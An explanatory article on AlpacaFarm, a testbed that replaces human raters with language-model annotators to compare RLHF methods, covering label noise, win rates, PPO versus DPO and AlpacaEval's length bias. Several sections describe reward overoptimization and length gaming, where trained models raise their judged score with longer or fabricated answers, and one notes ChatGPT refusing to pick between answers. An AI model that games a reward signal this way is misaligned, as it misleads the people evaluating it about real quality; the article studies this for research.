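# AlpacaFarm: simulating human preferences to compare RLHF methods

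## How AlpacaFarm replaced human raters with language models, May 2023

AlpacaFarm is a software testbed for comparing methods of training language models on human preferences. Nine researchers at Stanford University and the University of Toronto released it in May 2023. Normally a developer pays people to read two answers to the same instruction and pick the better one, many thousands of times. In AlpacaFarm, language models working from written prompts make those choices instead. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) describe its narrow purpose in *AlpacaFarm* as finding out quickly and cheaply which training method performs best, so that a developer can then run that method with real people. Training a good model directly on another model's choices, which researchers call AI feedback, is a different use that requires a different kind of simulated rater.

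### From preferences to a trained model

After its first round of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it further to give answers that people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. First, the model learns to imitate example answers, a process called supervised fine-tuning that produces the SFT model. Second, the SFT model writes competing answers to new instructions, and raters choose the better answer in each pair. The developer uses many of these choices, called pairwise preferences, to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Third, an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) in early systems, adjusts the SFT model so that its answers earn higher scores. This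 step needs instructions but no further human labels, because the reward model scores the answers.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which described OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the example answers, 33,000 for the preferences and 31,000 for the final optimization. Their raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

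Raters supply choices, yet the last step needs scores. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of answers A and B to the same instruction. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%. Only the gap between the scores matters, and solving for it gives

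r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the first formula. Two scores end up far apart when the raters nearly all agree, and close together when the raters split evenly.

PPO does not chase this score without restraint. In AlpacaFarm it maximizes the average of

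r(answer) − β × ln(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

where p and p₀ are the probabilities that the model under training and the original SFT model give to the answer. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. A large coefficient β keeps the model close to where it began. A small one leaves it freer to pursue reward, and so more exposed to overoptimization, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse in the eyes of the real judge.

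Researchers usually return to pairwise comparison to check whether RLHF has worked. A model's win rate is the percentage of instructions on which a judge prefers its answer to a reference model's answer. A model exactly as good as the reference scores 50%. Because the reference stays the same, researchers can compare the win rates of different methods directly.

### Why universities could not study it

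At the start of 2023, the companies that used RLHF published little about how they did it. OpenAI had disclosed that text-davinci-003 (Davinci003 for short) was the only model in its instruct series trained using reinforcement learning with PPO. Its predecessor already worked very well without it, so some people doubted whether the reinforcement learning step mattered at all, and it was hard for outsiders to find out.

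Human preference data was expensive and took days or weeks to collect. Lambert puts the data budgets that open groups could not afford at $100,000 to $1 million. No trusted automatic test existed for open-ended instructions, and human evaluation is expensive, hard to replicate and necessary again for every new version of a model. There was also almost no public RLHF code that had been shown to work. Reinforcement learning is notoriously hard to get working, and a researcher whose experiment failed could not easily tell whether the method or the implementation was at fault.

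AlpacaFarm has a component for each of these problems: simulated raters, an automatic evaluation and reference implementations of six methods. In a talk in October 2023, Dubois and colleagues compared it to a gym environment, an artificial task on which reinforcement-learning researchers test an algorithm before using it on anything real. Roboticists had long done this with simulated physics, but simulating the preferences of a group of people was new.

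### The model and the data

AlpacaFarm built on an earlier release by largely the same group. In March 2023 Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, in *Alpaca*, announced an instruction-following model that anyone could reproduce for under $600. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people, and prompted Davinci003 to produce more until they had 52,000, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on these pairs, which took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and Davinci003 89 times. The model attracted a great deal of attention, but it was a by-product. Taori explained in The Sequence's *Rohan Taori on Stanford's Alpaca, Alpaca Farm and the Future of LLMs* that the group was already working on AlpacaFarm, and that Alpaca was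 the supervised baseline from which any RLHF method begins.

For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues divided the Alpaca data as follows and kept the remaining 10,000 examples for later:

- 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning
- 10,000 instructions on which to collect pairwise preferences
- 20,000 unlabeled instructions for methods such as PPO
- 2,000 for validation, that is, for development and tuning

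AlpacaFarm divides its training data into three parts, in proportions loosely based on InstructGPT's. Preferences make up a quarter of the data, compared with over 40% in InstructGPT. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on the first part produced the SFT model from which all the compared methods start. That model generated two answers to each of the 10,000 preference instructions. Simulated annotators and human raters both judged these pairs, so the two sets of labels differ only in who judged them.

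### Thirteen simulated annotators

A simulated annotator is a language model prompted to choose between two answers. The prompt contains guidelines for a good answer, a few worked examples and the pair to judge. The group first tried a single prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4, but found its choices too consistent to simulate a group of human raters, who disagree with one another and are not always consistent with themselves.

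To imitate disagreement between people, AlpacaFarm uses a pool of 13 annotators built from prompts written at different stages of the project. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. The prompts differ in the number of worked examples, how many pairs the model judges at once and the format of the reply (plain text or a structured data object). Two of the GPT-4 prompts include an explicit preference, one for long answers and the other for short ones. All 13 annotators sample at temperature 1.0, meaning the model draws words at random according to its own probabilities, so the same annotator may give different verdicts on the same pair. The underlying model made the most difference, and annotators that shared a model tended to agree with each other.

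Simulated annotators often favoured whichever answer came first in the prompt, so AlpacaFarm shuffles the order every time. ChatGPT tended to refuse to choose, with replies such as "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences", even when told to pick one. The researchers made words like "Neither" and "Both" less likely in its output, or asked it for a short explanation followed by a yes-or-no field. To save money, they sent GPT-4 up to five pairs of answers in a single request, so that all of them shared one set of worked examples.

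Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators prefer text from the model they run on. In AlpacaFarm, Davinci003 wrote the example answers used to train the SFT model and is the reference model for the win rate, and four of the 13 simulated judges run on it. To limit the effect of this bias, Dubois and colleagues train all the methods they compare on the same data, so a preference for Davinci003's text should affect the methods about equally. The bias could still distort the level of the win rates and comparisons with outside models that learned from other data.

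### Coin tosses as label noise

Dubois and colleagues simulate the inconsistency of individual raters by reversing 25% of the preferences used in training. They do this by replacing half of the labels with fair coin tosses. Half of the tosses match the answer that the annotator would have chosen, so a quarter of all labels end up reversed. This also halves the cost of labeling, because the coin-toss labels don't require a language model.

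If the pool prefers answer A with probability P, a noisy label favours A with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × P. This keeps the order of the answers but shrinks the gap between their reward model scores, an effect the paper does not calculate. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap that a perfectly fitted reward model would assign equals the log-odds of the preference. If the pool chooses A 90% of the time, noise lowers the figure to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%, and the gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Even a unanimous preference becomes 75%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.10.

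That compression may partly explain why PPO needed a different KL coefficient β in simulation. The group used 0.02 with human data and 0.002 with simulated data, and attributed the difference to the scale of the reward model's scores. When scores shrink, the same penalty is larger relative to them, so β has to be smaller to compensate. Label noise is unlikely to explain the full factor of ten, though. In the example above it shrinks the gap by a factor of 2.6, human labels are noisy too, and the best β also depends on when training stops. Whatever the cause, anyone who finds good settings in simulation has to tune β again before training on human preferences.

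For evaluation, AlpacaFarm uses the same 13 annotators without the added random noise. The noise would change a win rate of W to 0.25 + 0.5 × W, which moves every model's win rate towards 50% without changing the models' order.

### The check against people

To test the simulated annotators, the AlpacaFarm team collected human labels for the same pairs from raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Five student authors first labelled a shared set of answer pairs, and 25 pairs on which most of them agreed became the entrance test. Of 34 candidates, the team selected the 16 who matched the authors' labels more than 70% of the time. (The paper's discussion of limitations puts the number of raters at 13, without explaining the difference.) The team instructed raters to consider whether an answer was helpful, natural and accurate, and then to follow their own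 preference. Median pay was $21 an hour. Labelling the preference split cost about $3,000, and each evaluation of a model cost another $242.

The selection affects the results somewhat, because the authors chose raters who think like them. The authors also compared each rater with GPT-4 during the work and dropped one who agreed with it around 50% of the time, the level expected by chance. That rater was probably careless, but the comparison still gave GPT-4 a small influence on which raters set the human standard it was judged against.

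Dubois and colleagues measured agreement as the share of pairs on which an annotator agrees with the majority of three human raters. They measured variance as how often one label differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Source of labels | Agreement with human majority | Variance | Cost per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human rater | 66% | 0.35 | $300 |
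| Pool of 13, no noise (evaluation) | 65% | 0.26 | $12 |
| Pool of 13, with noise (training) | lower, because of the noise | 0.43 | $6 |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | up to 68% | 0.1 | – |

If the noise is treated as coin tosses, the training pool's agreement should be about 57.5%. AlpacaFarm does not count this as a loss of faithfulness, because the noise favours neither answer and leaves the underlying preference unchanged.

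The simulated annotators' 65% rate of agreement with the human majority is close to the 66% that another human achieves. Both answers in a pair come from the same small model and are often much alike; in around 18% of cases the raters called their choice only slightly better. But two judges can predict the majority equally well and still err on different pairs. The majority vote of four simulated annotators from the pool differed from that of four humans on 38% of pairs. Combining votes cancels random error, so much of this disagreement probably reflects a real difference in preferences. The authors call this bias low, comparing it with the 33% for one of their best GPT-4 prompts.

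In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Dubois and colleagues report that a complete experiment costs $70 and takes hours in simulation, compared with $3,150 and several days with human raters. The $70 roughly equals the cost of 10,000 training labels at $6 per thousand plus one evaluation on the 805 test instructions at $12 per thousand.

The annotator that agreed best with people was a single GPT-4 prompt, at 68%, but AlpacaFarm did not base its simulator on it. The prompt agreed with people well enough to serve as a judge, but a simulator also has to reproduce what happens to a model that learns from the labels. Labels as regular as GPT-4's are easy for a reward model to learn, and methods trained on them showed no overoptimization, although the same methods trained on human labels did. A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that a model can be optimized for much longer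 than it really can.

The variance figures support adding noise to the simulated raters less strongly than AlpacaFarm suggests. A single GPT-4 prompt varies far less than human raters do, but the noisy pool's variance of 0.43 is about as far above the human 0.35 as the noise-free pool's 0.26 is below it. The researchers based their choice on behaviour in training. They tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and kept 25% because it was the lowest rate at which overoptimization appeared.

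## Which training methods won, and whether human feedback gave the same ranking

AlpacaFarm compares seven methods of learning from pairwise preferences. Because all seven use the same SFT model and preference data, a difference in win rate should come from the method. Dubois and colleagues published results for six of them at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and added the seventh, direct preference optimization (DPO), in a January 2024 revision.

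### How the methods work

PPO, best-of-n sampling, expert iteration and Quark all train a reward model first. They differ in how they use its scores.

At each PPO step in AlpacaFarm, the language model writes 512 answers to unlabeled instructions and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, predicts these scores. PPO makes answers that score above the prediction more probable and those that score below it less probable. It also applies the KL penalty and caps the size of each update. The team ran 390 steps, or ten passes through the 20,000 instructions, but the win rate peaked after 40 to 80 steps, or one to two passes.

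Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model as it is. The SFT model writes n answers to an instruction, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. Each reply costs n times as much computation, but there is no reinforcement learning to go wrong. Picking the best answer still moves the system away from the SFT model, and a short calculation gives the distance. Let u be the fraction of the SFT model's answers that score lower than the chosen one. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers it has the density n × u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

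KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The distance is 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.93 for n = 1,024. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. A model that often repeats itself moves less, because choosing among identical answers has no effect.

Expert iteration is meant to train the benefit of best-of-n into the model. The SFT model writes 16 answers to each unlabeled instruction, the reward model picks the best one, and the developer fine-tunes the SFT model on those answers. Other researchers repeat the cycle, but AlpacaFarm runs it once. Quark runs for many rounds, sorting the model's answers into groups by score in each one. AlpacaFarm's variant trains only on the top group, with a KL penalty.

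The remaining three methods learn from the pairs without a separate reward model. Binary FeedME fine-tunes the SFT model on only the preferred answer in each pair. It adapts an OpenAI method that trained on answers labelers had given the top mark. Binary reward conditioning trains on both answers, each preceded by a marker that labels it as preferred or rejected. To generate an answer, the developer supplies the "preferred" marker and the model continues from it.

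DPO starts from the same objective as PPO. That objective has an exact solution: multiply the SFT model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(answer) = β × ln(p(answer) / p₀(answer)) + a constant for each instruction

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. DPO puts this expression into the formula in place of a reward model's scores and adjusts the language model until its probabilities fit the raters' choices. The model doesn't have to generate new answers during training, which makes DPO much simpler to run than PPO.

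### The results

Each win rate below is against Davinci003. For the methods that learn from preferences, the simulated column shows a model trained on simulated labels and judged by simulated annotators, and the human column shows a model trained on human labels and judged by people. For the other systems, both columns show the same model, and only the judge changes. Asterisks mark models that the AlpacaFarm team did not train.

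| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4* | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT* | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 46.8 | – |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT 52k (the original Alpaca) | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT 10k (the common starting point) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark | 35.6 | – |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4 | – |
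| Davinci001* | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B* | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The human-feedback figure given for best-of-1024 is probably for best-of-16. Elsewhere, Dubois and colleagues report 51% for best-of-16 with human labels, and they list answer lengths for human-trained systems only up to n = 128.

Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest gain, raising LLaMA 7B's win rate with human judges from 6.5% to 44.3%. PPO added another 10.8 points. Expert iteration trailed best-of-n by 3 points in simulation and 5 with human judges, so training the model on the reward model's top picks captured only part of the benefit of using the reward model to choose among outputs. Binary FeedME lowered the fine-tuned model's win rate with human judges by 6.4 points.

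FeedME and reward conditioning performed poorly, so the team inferred that a learned reward model may be important. DPO's result, which they added later, counts against that, because DPO has no separate reward model and tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation. The team did not test DPO with human feedback. They also left Quark and reward conditioning out of the human trial because both had done badly in development. They made at least three tuning runs for each method, and conceded that more careful tuning might change how PPO compares with expert iteration and Quark.

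Most of these figures have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of roughly 2.4. PPO leads best-of-n by 4.4 points with human feedback but by only 1.8 in simulation, which is too small a lead to establish from the simulation alone which method is better.

### What the correlation of 0.98 rests on

AlpacaFarm's main claim is that its ranking of methods matches the human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. This statistic compares two orderings of the same N systems. If d is the difference between a system's places in the two orderings, then

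ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N × (N² − 1))

Ten systems in the table have both simulated and human win rates. The two rankings are the same except that PPO and ChatGPT swap adjacent places, as do the two SFT models. The squared rank differences therefore sum to 4, which gives a Spearman correlation of ρ = 1 − 24/990 = 0.976, so the published figure is correct.

The correlation is also inflated by GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and LLaMA 7B, which are not products of the methods under test. Some of them are very easy to place, since any sensible judge would put GPT-4 first and a LLaMA model without instruction training last. Without these four, ρ falls to 1 − 12/210 = 0.94, which the paper also reports. Two of the remaining six systems are SFT models, which use no preferences, so only PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration and binary FeedME test whether training on simulated labels predicts the results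 of training on human ones. All four came out in the same order both times. Two random orderings of four items would match once in 24 tries, so this result is encouraging but weak evidence for a general claim about training methods.

The two reversals have different explanations. People preferred SFT 10k to SFT 52k by 3.6 points, while the simulated annotators preferred SFT 52k by 2.5, and both gaps are small enough to be chance. PPO led ChatGPT by 2.2 points with human judges, well within the error, but ChatGPT led by 14.6 in simulation, about six standard errors. This second reversal arises partly because the comparison involves two PPO models, one trained on human labels and one on simulated labels, but only one ChatGPT. The researchers did not believe that a 7-billion-parameter model had really overtaken ChatGPT, and attributed ChatGPT's result with human judges to the length limit they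 had set for its answers.

### Overoptimization

PPO's place in the ranking also depends on when training stops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had studied why in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimized against one of the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

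With d as the square root of the KL distance from the initial model, the gold score followed

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n
- d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in PPO). For best-of-n the peak lies at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. More preference data and larger reward models gave better gold scores. Reinforcement learning covered far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the distances of 1.84 and 5.93 cannot serve to compare best-of-n with PPO.

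In AlpacaFarm, the human win rate rose and then fell as PPO ran for more steps and as best-of-n chose from more answers. The noisy simulated annotators reproduced this pattern. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1024 ranked far above PPO, even though people preferred PPO. With such labels, the method that uses the most computation will tend to rank first.

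### Was the noise tuned to give the right answer?

To find out what caused the fall, Dubois and colleagues separately varied the source of the labels (one GPT-4 prompt or the pool of 13 annotators) and whether they added noise. Without added noise, best-of-n kept improving with n for both sources. With noise, overoptimization appeared even for the single prompt, and it was strongest with the pool. The effect grew stronger as they reversed more of the labels, and the 25% rate they kept was the lowest they tried that produced it.

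One objection is that the team chose the noise level because it produced the result they wanted. If so, they built the overoptimization into the simulator, and it isn't evidence that the simulator is realistic.

The variance figures strengthen the objection. Suppose that each label matches its source's usual choice with probability q, the same for every pair. The majority of three labels then makes the usual choice with probability m = 3q² − 2q³, and the variance is the probability that a fourth label differs from that majority, q(1 − m) + (1 − q)m. The noise-free pool's variance of 0.26 corresponds to q = 0.80. Reversing a quarter of the labels lowers q to 0.65 and gives a variance of 0.43, which is what the team measured. Matching the human variance of 0.35 takes q = 0.73, or a reversal rate of only 11%. If half of the pairs are clear-cut and the other half are toss-ups, the rate is about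 16%. Both rates are below 17.5%, where the simulator still showed no overoptimization, so human inconsistency, as AlpacaFarm measures it, does not justify reversing 25% of the labels.

The noise added to the simulator can be defended as ordinary calibration to a known result, because the win rate also falls with human labels. The team set the noise by looking at best-of-n curves, not at the order of the methods, so the agreement in ranking is still a partly separate test. Human preferences may also be harder for a reward model to learn than GPT-4's for reasons other than randomness, and the extra noise may stand in for that difficulty.

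The ablation cannot show that noise causes overoptimization in general, because Gao and colleagues found overoptimization even with perfectly consistent labels. They also showed that if a reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed error, choosing higher scores always raises the expected true reward, though by less than the scores suggest. For the true reward to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern, for example because the reward model overrates certain unusual answers. Noisy labels presumably contribute by leaving the reward model badly trained, as would too little data or too small a network.

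Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the quantity of data matters. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL distance. Once K passes about ln M, further optimization gains nothing and risks overoptimization. Going from AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the ceiling in this formula by only 12%. They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The peak gain followed the square root of ln M closely. It still did so, with slightly more scatter, when random noise had changed 33.6% of the labels.

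### AlpacaFarm's reward model as the judge

The AlpacaFarm team had released the 7-billion-parameter reward model that they trained on human preferences. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used it as the gold model in a copy of Gao's experiment, with and without 25% label noise. To test whether several reward models together are harder to exploit than one, they trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

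For best-of-n, taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its reward models eliminated overoptimization up to n = 12,500. Taking the plain average still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, because one reward model that badly overrates an answer can pull the average up. In the noisy setting, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With PPO, ensembles also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

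Coste and colleagues also had trouble seeing overoptimization in best-of-n without label noise, and noted that this agreed with AlpacaFarm's ablation. This gives some independent support for adding noise, at least at this scale. But their judge was a larger reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's 10,000 human-labelled pairs. The experiment shows that ensembles protect against the differences between small reward models and this larger one, but it would not detect any mistakes the larger model makes about what people prefer.

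### Did PPO keep its lead over DPO?

DPO became popular soon after AlpacaFarm appeared, but its tie with PPO at 46.8% left open which method was better. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that PPO was. On a dialogue dataset with human preferences, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. On competitive programming problems, PPO solved 22.4% of the test set and DPO solved none. The programming result is weak evidence about RLHF because PPO's reward came from running the code against test cases, not from a learned reward model.

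Xu and colleagues explain DPO's weakness with a small example. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain a single comparison, in which the first beat the second. DPO's training objective is fully met once the second answer has probability zero. The model may then give 90% of its probability to the third answer, which nobody has rated and which the SFT model would never have produced. PPO cannot produce this result, because the KL penalty applies to every answer the model writes during training. The danger is greatest when the rated answers are unlike the model's own. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned on the Alpaca data was trained with DPO on preferences over other models' answers. Only 55.4% of its replies were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the preference dataset before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%.

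DPO didn't have this problem in AlpacaFarm, because the SFT model itself wrote both answers in every pair. That may be why DPO did so well there.

PPO is easy to run badly. With a batch size of 64 and no refinements, it cut the success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the training signal, enlarging the batch and slowly updating the reference model raised the rate to 44.4%. Dubois and colleagues had run into the same instability and fixed it by normalizing the signal over the whole batch. The result of a comparison between DPO and PPO can therefore depend on the quality of the PPO code.

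A broader test found a smaller gap. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO and with DPO on each of the same five datasets. PPO had the higher average on all five, but by only 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. In instruction following, the ability that AlpacaFarm measures, PPO led by only 0.1 points. It led by 3.4 points on one component of that score, AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test that grew out of AlpacaFarm's evaluation.

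The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method. Across 14 preference datasets, the model's average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. AlpacaFarm's human preferences were among the less useful, and training on them lowered the score slightly, from 56.8 to 56.2. Ivison and colleagues started with a stronger model than the one that generated AlpacaFarm's answers, so it may have had little to learn from them.

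Later research has also shown that DPO can overoptimize even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates under DPO and similar methods follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. DPO's results can also depend on which pairs the raters compare. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows this with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a model too simple to represent every possible ranking. When each pair was compared ten times, DPO made the best answer the most probable, at 48%. When the first and third answers were compared 50 times and each other pair only five times, DPO made the best answer the least probable, at 21%.

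PPO's lead has held, but it is small for instruction following and depends on careful implementation. In the two direct comparisons, Xu and colleagues evaluated the final models with GPT-4 and reward models, while Ivison and colleagues used automatic benchmarks. Neither study used human judges for the final models, so neither provides the human win rate for DPO that is missing from AlpacaFarm's table.

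## AlpacaEval and the problem of answer length, 2023 to 2026

AlpacaFarm used test instructions and judges to compare training methods. This evaluation outlasted the simulator and became a public leaderboard called AlpacaEval, which researchers were still using in 2026. Its main weakness was that it favored long answers, a bias the AlpacaFarm team had noticed but not corrected.

### The test instructions

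The test set combines 805 instructions from five public sources:

- 252 from Self-Instruct, a project on generating instructions with a language model
- 188 from Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot
- 156 from Koala, a chatbot built on LLaMA
- 129 from Anthropic's data on helpfulness
- 80 from Vicuna, another LLaMA chatbot

Typical instructions ask for the causes of the Great Depression, help with handwriting or ideas for children's toys.

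Dubois and colleagues wanted the evaluation set to resemble what people really ask. They had recordings from the public demo of Alpaca, but its terms of use did not let them publish the data. They picked 200 instructions from the recordings by hand, leaving out personal details, unsafe requests and questions about the chatbot itself. They then computed simulated win rates for 11 systems on both the demo instructions and the evaluation set. Plotted against each other, the win rates lay close to a straight line, with an r² of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit).

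The same simulated annotators judged both sets, so this check tests the choice of instructions and not the judges. The wide spread of systems makes a high r² easier to reach, as it did with the rank correlation of 0.98. Both sets consist of fairly simple, single-turn requests.

### From simulator to leaderboard

Eight of AlpacaFarm's nine authors released AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, in 2023. Anyone could run a model on its 805 instructions and submit the answers, and by March 2024 it listed more than 120 models. AlpacaEval dropped the pool of annotators and the label noise that AlpacaFarm used to reproduce human inconsistency, because a leaderboard should give the same result every time. It used a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0 instead. It also raised the limit on answers from 300 tokens (word fragments) to 2,000 and regenerated Davinci003's reference answers without the old limit,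 so its win rates are not comparable with AlpacaFarm's.

The team tested candidate judges on about 650 pairs of answers, each rated by four people. The GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human rater and 62.2% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. But when the team ranked nine models by each judge's verdicts, the GPT-4 ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, while the longer-answer rule's ranking had a correlation of only 0.27. The team acknowledged that nine models are too few for a precise figure, but the gap shows that a judge can match most individual votes and still rank models badly.

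GPT-4 soon won 95.3% of its comparisons with Davinci003, which left little room for better models to score higher. AlpacaEval 2.0, released on 3 January 2024, made GPT-4 Turbo both the reference model and the judge. The judge now indicates the better answer with a single token. The win rate is the average probability it assigns to the evaluated model, so a narrow preference counts for less than a strong one. A full evaluation costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes.

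A model used as both judge and reference may favor its own answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by having GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Claude and Mistral both placed GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. The gaps between models varied more by judge. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 15.1 points when Claude was the judge and by 2.0 when Mistral was.

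### How length came in

Human raters in AlpacaFarm preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and simulated annotators 64%. When only one answer contained a list, people chose it 69% of the time and simulated annotators 63%. Dubois and colleagues saw this similarity as a strength of the simulator, since it was meant to reproduce human preferences, and they did not correct for the preference for length.

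Training made the answers longer. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters. After 40 steps of PPO on human preferences they averaged 683, and after 20 steps on simulated preferences they averaged 638. Best-of-16 answers averaged about 570 whether the preferences were human or simulated. Longer answers did not always win. LLaMA 7B averaged 950 characters and lost almost every comparison, and binary FeedME raised the SFT model's average to 371 characters but lowered its win rate.

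The extra text was sometimes false. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model answered only that the German people had made it. The PPO model trained on simulated preferences gave a long history in which Tubal and Jabal tribes arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans later conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". The PPO model trained on human preferences was more accurate but called Otto von Bismarck a mayor of Berlin. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether their training had improved the models' knowledge or faithfulness.

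Length also explains much of why human raters surprisingly ranked ChatGPT below PPO. ChatGPT's answers were limited to 1,000 characters, averaged 333, and won 52.9% of their comparisons. On AlpacaEval, without the limit, ChatGPT won 89% and the PPO model won 44%. The judge and the reference answers had also changed, so the length limit may not explain the whole difference.

The closeness of the 62% and 64% figures was weaker support than it seemed, because both came from pairs of answers by the same SFT model, before any method had optimized for the judges' approval. They did not measure how the judges would treat a model that had learned to write answers more than twice as long.

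### How much of RLHF's gain was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this on three other preference datasets: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack) and machine-generated preferences over dialogue (RLCD). They trained LLaMA 7B models with PPO and grouped the answers from before and after training by length. If PPO improved answers in ways other than length, the reward should rise within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came within groups. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit and could not grow much.

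They then threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators judged the results against the SFT model:

| Dataset | Win rate with learned reward (%) | Win rate with length-only reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58 | 56 |
| Stack | 58 | 59 |
| RLCD | 63 | 64 |

Another test by Singhal and colleagues suggests that the judges did not simply count words. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while PPO with the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suggest that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with more description. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence against the reward models, which did almost no better than a one-line formula. No people judged the final answers, so human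 raters might have seen a difference that the simulated ones missed.

### The length-controlled win rate

Once developers competed for places on the leaderboard, they could gain from long answers whether or not users wanted them. On 12 March 2024, AlpacaEval adopted a default correction that estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

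P(model preferred) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts log-odds into a probability. The terms are

- model term: θ(model) − θ(reference), the difference in general quality
- length term: φ × tanh((model's length − reference's length) / s), where s is the standard deviation of the length differences
- instruction term: (ψ(model) − ψ(reference)) × γ, where γ stands for the difficulty of the instruction

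Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so once an answer is much longer than the reference, further length hardly matters. After fitting the coefficients, the program removes the length term and averages the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions.

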